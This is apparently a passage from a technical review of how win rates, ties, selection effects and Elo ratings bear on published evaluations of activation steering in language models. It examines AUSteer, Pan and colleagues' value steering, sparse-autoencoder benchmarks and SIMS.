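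The interval would then be +22.0 ± 13.5, or +8.5 to +35.5, which is good evidence that AUSteer beats the unsteered model according to this judge. Ties would narrow the interval, and there probably were some. SADI's 13.5 percent of 200 prompts is 27 more wins than losses. Without ties, wins and losses would add up to 200, so their difference would be even. Since 27 is odd, the judge must have declared at least one tie if each prompt had one verdict.

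With one tie, SADI's interval would be −0.2 to +27.2, which just includes zero. With about 20 percent ties, it would be roughly +1 to +26, so we can't tell whether SADI's own gain is significant without the missing tie count.

Whether AUSteer is better than SADI is harder to establish. The gap is 8.5 points, and its variance depends on how often the two methods succeed on the same prompts:

variance of the gap = (V_A + V_S − 2 × covariance)/n

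V_A and V_S are the variances of the two methods' scores on a single prompt. The covariance is high if both methods tend to win and lose on the same prompts. The next table gives the margin for the 8.5-point gap under different assumptions.

| Correlation between the methods' verdicts | Almost no ties | 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±19 | ±16 |
| 0.5 | ±14 | ±11 |
| 0.8 | ±8.6 | ±7.2 |

Among these cases, the gap is significant only when the correlation is high and there are many ties. Which case applies can't be determined from the published averages. Someone with both methods' verdicts on each prompt could subtract them and calculate the margin directly. Another option is to have the judge compare AUSteer's answers with SADI's.

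The paper's other results partly support the researchers' claim. The feed-forward version also led SADI by 4.5 points on Gemma2-9B and 8.5 on Qwen3-8B. Leads on three models are more persuasive than a lead on one, although the tests used the same 200 prompts and so aren't independent. The attention version led SADI by only 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points on the three models, so the size of AUSteer's lead depends heavily on the version.

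### Choosing the best result

When an evaluator reports the best of several steering settings, luck alone can produce a large gain. Suppose ten settings all have a true net difference of zero, with 20 percent ties and 200 prompts. Each result has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the highest of ten independent results is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above zero. The winning setting would show an average gain of about 10 points, or about 22 with only 40 prompts. Similar settings tend to rise and fall together on the same prompts, which normally reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

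Feng and colleagues searched values from 1 to 100 for both the steering strength and the number of activations to change. Their description of the full search doesn't mention separate tuning prompts. They also tuned the rival methods, which makes the comparison fairer but could inflate every method's gain over the unsteered model. A quicker search on 100 validation prompts produced the same ΔWR of 22.0 on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, so the full search may not have inflated that figure much.

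In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) report a clearer case of an early result shrinking. They built steering directions for 171 emotions and tested some of them on a small cybersecurity model. The test had 171 hacking subtasks with exact answers, so it needed no judge. Each complete run used one seed, a number that sets the random choices in sampling.

The direction for "calm" raised the success rate by 6.4 points in its first run. As the researchers added runs, the average gain changed:

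| Seeds | Average gain from "calm" (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4 |
| 3 | +2.9 |
| 5 | +1.4 |
| 10 | +2.1 |

The 95 percent interval at ten seeds includes zero. The estimated effect was likely to shrink somewhat with more seeds, because "calm" was chosen for extra runs after doing well in a screen of 29 conditions. The unsteered model's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds. If steering had no effect and left that spread unchanged, the best of 29 single runs would still average nearly 5 points above the unsteered mean.

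Choosing a steering condition for each category caused a similar problem. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested 14 conditions in seven categories of hacking challenge, and none of the 98 effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Picking the best condition for each category in hindsight gave a combined gain of 4.0 points. In new runs, the model classified each challenge from its description and applied a direction chosen for that category, and the gain was 1.6 points (interval −0.4 to +3.6).

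A more flexible version, which chose among three directions at every step, gained 4.2 points over ten seeds, with an interval of +2.2 to +6.1. It was the only improvement at ten seeds whose interval excluded zero, but the researchers didn't adjust that interval for the many conditions they had tried. They also ran this version on a different machine from the unsteered runs. Every run used the same 171 subtasks, so the interval reflects variation between runs on those subtasks and doesn't show how the version would perform on other subtasks.

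## What published comparisons of steered models found

Few published win rates for steered models come from the same kind of comparison, although they look alike. Pan and colleagues' study is closest to the design described so far, because its judge saw a steered and an unsteered answer from the same model side by side. Other researchers compared steered models with GPT-4 or with models steered by other methods, or had people rate one model at a time.

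### Steering one value at a time

Pan and colleagues wanted a model to stress whichever value a user cares about without changing how much it stresses the other values. They used four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B answered 200 climate questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It answered each question once without steering and once for each target value under each of nine steering methods.

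DeepSeek-Chat judged which answer in each pair put more emphasis on a named value, with ties allowed. It compared each pair three times for each of the four values, with the answers in random order each time. The majority verdict counted, and a tie was worth half a win.

Across all their experiments, the researchers collected 350,910 votes on 128,270 comparisons. The main result for any one method uses only 3,200 comparisons (200 questions × four targets × four judged values). Because these all come from the same 200 questions, the sampling error is much larger than one would expect from the overall total.

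### The net steering effect

The study summarises each method with three numbers:

target effect = half-tie win rate on the value the researchers steered toward

spillover = average half-tie win rate on the other three values

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

Despite its name, the net steering effect is not the net difference, d. The net difference subtracts losses from wins on a single question to the judge. The net steering effect subtracts the win rate on some questions to the judge from the win rate on another. Since a half-tie win rate equals (1 + d)/2, the two measures are related by

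net steering effect = (d on the target value − average d on the other values)/2

Suppose steering toward social justice produces 40 percent wins, 40 percent ties and 20 percent losses when the judge looks for social justice. The net difference is +20 points and the target effect is 60 percent. If the other three values also average 60 percent, the steering raised them as much, on average, as the target, so the net steering effect is zero, the same score as steering that did nothing.

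### What the correction changed

Steering directions for different values often overlap, so a push along one is partly a push along the others. Pan and colleagues correct for this by mixing in some of the other directions with negative weights. If D holds the directions and w lists the emphasis the user wants, they replace the plain push Dw with

DG⁻¹w, where G = DᵀD

G lists how much each pair of directions overlaps. If two directions of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, a push of 1 along the first also moves the hidden state 0.8 along the second. The corrected push uses 2.78 of the first direction and −2.22 of the second, which moves the state 1 along the first and 0 along the second.

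The table gives the main results for three ways of building the directions. "Contrast" averages over many examples, "ActAdd" uses a single pair, and "RepE" takes the direction along which contrasting examples vary most.

| Directions | Correction | Target effect | Spillover | Published net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 |
| Contrast | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 |
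| RepE | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | +3.7 |
| RepE | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | +7.8 |
| ActAdd | No | 52.1% | 48.2% | +3.2 |
| ActAdd | Yes | 53.4% | 46.9% | +6.4 |

(For uncorrected ActAdd, subtracting the published percentages gives 3.9, not 3.2. The other rows agree to within 0.2 points.)

The rise from +5.9 to +14.0 with contrast directions is statistically significant, but only 1.6 points of it came from a larger target effect. The other 6.5 points came from lower spillover, so the rise doesn't show that steering works more than twice as well.

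A spillover of 50 percent would mean that steering left the other values alone. Uncorrected steering was already at 49.4 percent, so this experiment had almost no average leakage to remove, although the paper describes ordinary steering as raising all values together. The correction lowered spillover to 42.9 percent, which means the corrected answers emphasized the other values less than the unsteered answers did. It was only supposed to stop steering from affecting those values. One possible reason for the drop is the 256-token limit, since an answer that uses more words on one value has fewer left for the rest.

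The net steering effect gives equal weight to more emphasis on the target value and less emphasis on the others, but a user who asked for more about social justice may not have wanted less about cost. When the researchers steered toward duties to future generations, the target effect was 48.8 percent, slightly below the 50 percent of an even contest, yet the net effect was +2.7 points because emphasis on the other values fell further. Counting individual votes instead of majorities raises the target effect to 50.9 percent, so its direction depends on how the votes are combined.

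The steering also worked better on questions that already brought up the target value. The net effect of corrected contrast steering averaged +21.5 points on those questions and +8.2 on the rest, so the overall figure depends on the mix of climate questions.

### Other models and judges

The correction improved the net effect on two other models and with other judges, but the gain didn't always come from the same place.

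| Steered model | Judge | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | DeepSeek-Chat | 55.2% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 42.9% | +5.9 → +14.0 |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 52.3% → 58.4% | 48.3% → 44.9% | +4.0 → +13.5 |
| Llama 8B | DeepSeek-Chat | 50.2% → 52.9% | 48.9% → 48.9% | +1.2 → +4.0 |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-Chat | 59.6% → 65.0% | 57.1% → 57.8% | +2.5 → +7.2 |

The top two rows give two judges' scores for the same answers. Both sets of scores show a gain of 8 to 10 points, but most of it comes from lower spillover in DeepSeek-Chat's scores and from a stronger target effect in Llama 8B's. The overall gain is therefore better established than the explanation for it. Qwen 7B is the only model in the table whose uncorrected steering clearly raised the other values, and the correction did not lower them.

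Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers to 50 of the questions. For corrected contrast steering, it gave a net effect of +15.4 points, compared with +15.3 from DeepSeek-Chat. But the two judges gave the same verdict in 59.2 percent of 7,200 individual comparisons, and in 73.0 percent of those where neither declared a tie. Many of these disagreements evidently cancel out in the average.

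Rewording the question had a larger effect. The researchers took 50 pairs, each with one corrected and one uncorrected answer, and asked the judge which answer put more emphasis on the target value. The judge chose the corrected answer 20 times with the original wording, 24 times when asked which answer "expresses this value more strongly", and 33 times when told that one answer prioritised the value and asked which one. The net difference between the methods moved from −20 to +32 points with no change to the answers. The researchers had deliberately balanced the sample, so these figures can't be used to estimate which method is better.

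### What people saw

Human annotators judged 240 of the pairs under the same instructions, without knowing which answer came from the steered model. Their majority verdict matched DeepSeek-Chat's on 70.4 percent of pairs. Three annotators who labelled every pair agreed with each other at about the same rate, so the judge did roughly as well as another person would have. The researchers excluded one annotator whose labels matched neither the other annotators' nor the judge's, which may have raised the agreement a little.

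The paper reports only how often people picked the steered answer, counting ties as failures. For the target value, this rate rose from 14.9 percent without the correction to 32.7 percent with it. For the other values, it rose from 11.5 to 13.6 percent. These percentages imply 7 wins in 47 comparisons without the correction and 16 in 49 with it for the target value, and 9 in 78 and 9 in 66 for the other values.

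Pan and colleagues say their automated results show this pattern, which supports the claim that corrected steering is more specific. But human judgments showed a stronger target effect and no fall in spillover wins, while DeepSeek-Chat's judgments showed nearly the reverse. The human counts are small, and the target result is about two standard errors from no difference. Readers cannot convert these figures into the half-tie win rates used everywhere else in the paper without the numbers of ties and losses. Spillover could also have fallen through extra losses, which a count of wins would miss.

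### Win rate and steering strength

Win rates can vary with steering strength, so Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3B with contrast directions at five strengths, using 20 questions at each.

| Strength | Target, uncorrected | Spillover, uncorrected | Target, corrected | Spillover, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
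| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 47.3% |

The target effect mostly rose with steering strength. Without correction, spillover stayed flat, so the net effect climbed from −0.6 to +11.7 points. This conflicts with the paper's statement that stronger steering doesn't help because it raises the target effect and the spillover in proportion.

The main experiment also used a strength of 26, and its 200 questions gave a corrected target effect of 56.8 percent and spillover of 42.9 percent. Here the rates are 17 to 20 points higher, at 73.8 and 63.3 percent, but the net effects are fairly close, at +14.0 in the main experiment and +10.4 here. A shift that raises every win rate by the same amount cancels in the subtraction, which is one advantage of the net steering effect over the target effect alone.

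The researchers checked fluency at strength 26, where GPT-4o rated unsteered answers 4.16 out of 5, uncorrected steered answers 3.98 and corrected ones 4.00. The table doesn't show whether the answers were still good at strength 45.

On Llama 8B with ActAdd directions, the corrected net effect was −0.4 points at strength 15, +12.5 at 20, zero at 25 and −7.9 at 30. Each figure comes from 20 questions and two target values, so most of the variation is probably noise. A fuller test at strength 20, with 100 questions, gave +4.8 and +4.0 points for the same two values. Their average is almost two thirds lower than the original +12.5, and the best result from a small search usually shrinks in this way when retested.

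### Ranking strengths with Elo ratings

Instead of comparing each strength only with the base model, an evaluator can have every setting compete with every other and summarise the verdicts as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. The predicted half-tie win rate of A against B is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where each R is a rating. Equal ratings predict 50 percent, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64 percent. After each comparison, the evaluator updates the rating:

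new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted win rate)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each rating change. With K = 32 and equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The final ratings depend slightly on the order of the comparisons, so evaluators often fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the same predictions on a different scale.

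Suppose the base model ends a tournament with a rating of 1,000, and the same model at steering strengths 1, 2 and 4 has ratings of 1,060, 1,090 and 980. Strength 2 should then beat the base model about 63 percent of the time, and strength 4 about 47 percent. The tournament has to include the base model, because otherwise one of the steered settings would rank first even if all of them were worse than no steering.

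Herbster and colleagues checked their 0-to-100 scores with a tournament of this general kind. Like a win rate, an Elo rating ignores the margin of each win, so ratings and scores could still give conflicting results for a steering strength that improves most answers slightly and ruins a few.

### A curve that changes with time

The best strength may also depend on how long people use the model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, from −1 (colder and more formal) to +1 (warmer and more personal). In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with strength, while coherence showed no significant trend.

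In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were each assigned one version and talked to it every weekday for four weeks. They rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Participants rated the warmer versions 7.4 points higher for engagement and 5.4 points higher for likeability than the colder versions, but no higher for helpfulness. Ratings peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the highest strength.

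The warmer versions led by 11 points on engagement in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth. A judge who compares two answers once sees only something like the first session, so someone who picks a steering strength from head-to-head tests could choose one that users later tire of.

These ratings can't be converted into win rates because each participant used only one version, so nobody compared two answers to the same prompt. The 7.4-point difference is between warm and cold steering, so it doesn't measure how far either was from the unsteered model.

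### Win rates against another steering method

Wu and colleagues compared every other method in their benchmark with steering by sparse autoencoders. They tested 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma models, with ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths and the other five to test the chosen strength. The table gives averages over the sites.

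| Method | Mean score (out of 2) | Win rate against sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction trained to detect and produce a concept | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 34.3% |

The paper's text gives win rates of 88.0 percent for ReFT-r1 and 61.6 percent for the difference of averages. Both are higher than the rates in the table, and the text does not explain the discrepancy.

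The bottom row shows how much the tie rule matters. At one site, the supervised steering vector had a mean score of 0.001, so it failed on nearly every concept, yet its win rate was 32.0 percent. A method that scores zero can't beat anything, so almost all of that figure must be half-credit for ties. This implies that sparse autoencoders also scored zero on about 64 percent of the concepts.

The comparison can be used to rank the methods. It leaves out the unsteered model, which would score close to zero anyway because the test requires every answer to mention an assigned concept.

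### The 2026 rebuttal

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that sparse autoencoders may have done badly partly because their features, the candidate directions an autoencoder finds, had poor labels. A language model had guessed what each feature represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features from data instead. They looked for features active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches after filtering out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output.

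They then steered Gemma-2-9B with each feature on 20 instructions. They chose the steering strength separately for each feature and tested it on held-out instructions. With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that the original result understated what sparse autoencoders can do. The claim that they do "as well as LoRA" has weaker support, because the LoRA scores come from the earlier paper and from different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap between feature steering and prompting nearly closed on the concept rating. They also say that the original study used one strength for all features, but Wu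 and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept, so it is unclear how much that change contributed.

The rebuttal reports ratings, not win rates, but it affects how to read the earlier win rates. A stronger common opponent would have lowered every other method's win rate, even if those methods had stayed the same.

### Win rates against GPT models

*Self-Improving Model Steering* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SIMS, a method that builds steering directions from a model's own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate ranking model sorts them into better and worse, and the difference between the two groups is used to update the steering. The steered model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The researchers describe this as steering without external supervision, which is true of the example answers, since the model writes them itself,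 but less clearly true of the ranking model.

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o compared Llama-3-8B's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B without steering, with ordinary steering based on UltraFeedback (a dataset of pre-ranked answers), and after three rounds of SIMS.

| Answer limit | Measure | Unsteered | Ordinary steering | SIMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Length-controlled win rate | 2.86% | 18.36% | 20.06% |
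| 128 tokens | Raw win rate | 3.35% | 5.12% | 5.93% |
| 2,048 tokens | Length-controlled win rate | 20.63% | 22.86% | 26.35% |
| 2,048 tokens | Raw win rate | 21.80% | 22.05% | 23.69% |

The paper's main results use the shorter limit. After one round of SIMS, the length-controlled win rate had already risen from 2.86 to 11.89, which the researchers call a 315 percent increase. The raw win rate rose from 3.35 to 4.00, or about five more wins on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

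At 128 tokens, most of Llama's answers were probably much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the length correction had little basis for separating length from quality. At 2,048 tokens, where answers could reach their natural length, the gain from SIMS was a more believable and much less dramatic 5.7 points with length control and 1.9 without.

Zhu and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the opponent. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted its grades to wins and losses before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. SIMS scored 15.3 after one round and 25.1 after two. The introduction gives 33.4 for the third round, but the detailed results list that score under a variant that learns only from the prompts with the clearest gap between good and bad answers. If the score is a win rate, even this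 variant lost about two thirds of its comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Like the win rates Xiong and colleagues measured against GPT-4, these results don't show how often the steered model would beat its own base model.

### Agreement between the studies

The published comparisons agree most clearly that a written instruction is hard to beat. Prompting led every steering method in both sets of ratings on the concept benchmark. Pan and colleagues found a net steering effect of +16.9 points when they asked the model to emphasise a value, against +14.0 for corrected steering, a gap that chance could explain. On a subset of 50 questions, three phrasings of the instruction ranged from +12.6 to +29.2, so the result depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, since the prompted answers used random sampling and a limit of 200 tokens.

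Combining an instruction with corrected steering at half strength worked better than either method alone, reaching +27.7 points on 100 questions. Fluency was about the same as with steering alone. It may be more useful for developers to ask whether steering adds anything to a good prompt than whether it can replace one.

The studies also show that an average can hide opposite effects. Steering toward social justice with corrected RepE directions had a net effect of −5.4 points, although the method's average was +7.8. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary steering raised the average score on eight standard benchmarks by 1.9 points, with a gain of 8.3 on science questions and a loss of 4.1 on trivia.

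### Figures that can't be compared

| Study | What the steered answers faced | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The same model without steering | DeepSeek-Chat, with other judges as checks | Emphasis on a named value |
| Wu and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder steering | A language model, rating answers separately | Concept, relevance and fluency |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Nothing, ratings only | A language model | Concept, relevance and fluency |
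| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Overall preference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Nothing, one model per person | The people using it | How engaging, likeable and helpful it was |

The +14.0 from Pan and colleagues and AUSteer's +22.0 are on different scales, so comparing them does not show which method steers better. The +22.0 is wins minus losses, as in the BPO study, while the +14.0 is the difference between two win rates that count each tie as half a win. Converting the target effect of 56.8 percent to wins minus losses gives +13.6 points, which is close to 14.0 only by coincidence. Even on the same scale, the two figures would measure different things, because one judge looked for the better answer and the other for more emphasis on a value.

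None of the five studies in the table reports separate head-to-head results against the base model for mathematics, coding, commonsense, writing and red-teaming. Zhu and colleagues covered the widest range, with open-ended instructions, commonsense and knowledge tests, and a test for toxic text, but they used head-to-head judging only for the open-ended instructions. Filling in the missing categories from other papers would mix models, steering methods and judges, any of which could cause a difference between categories.
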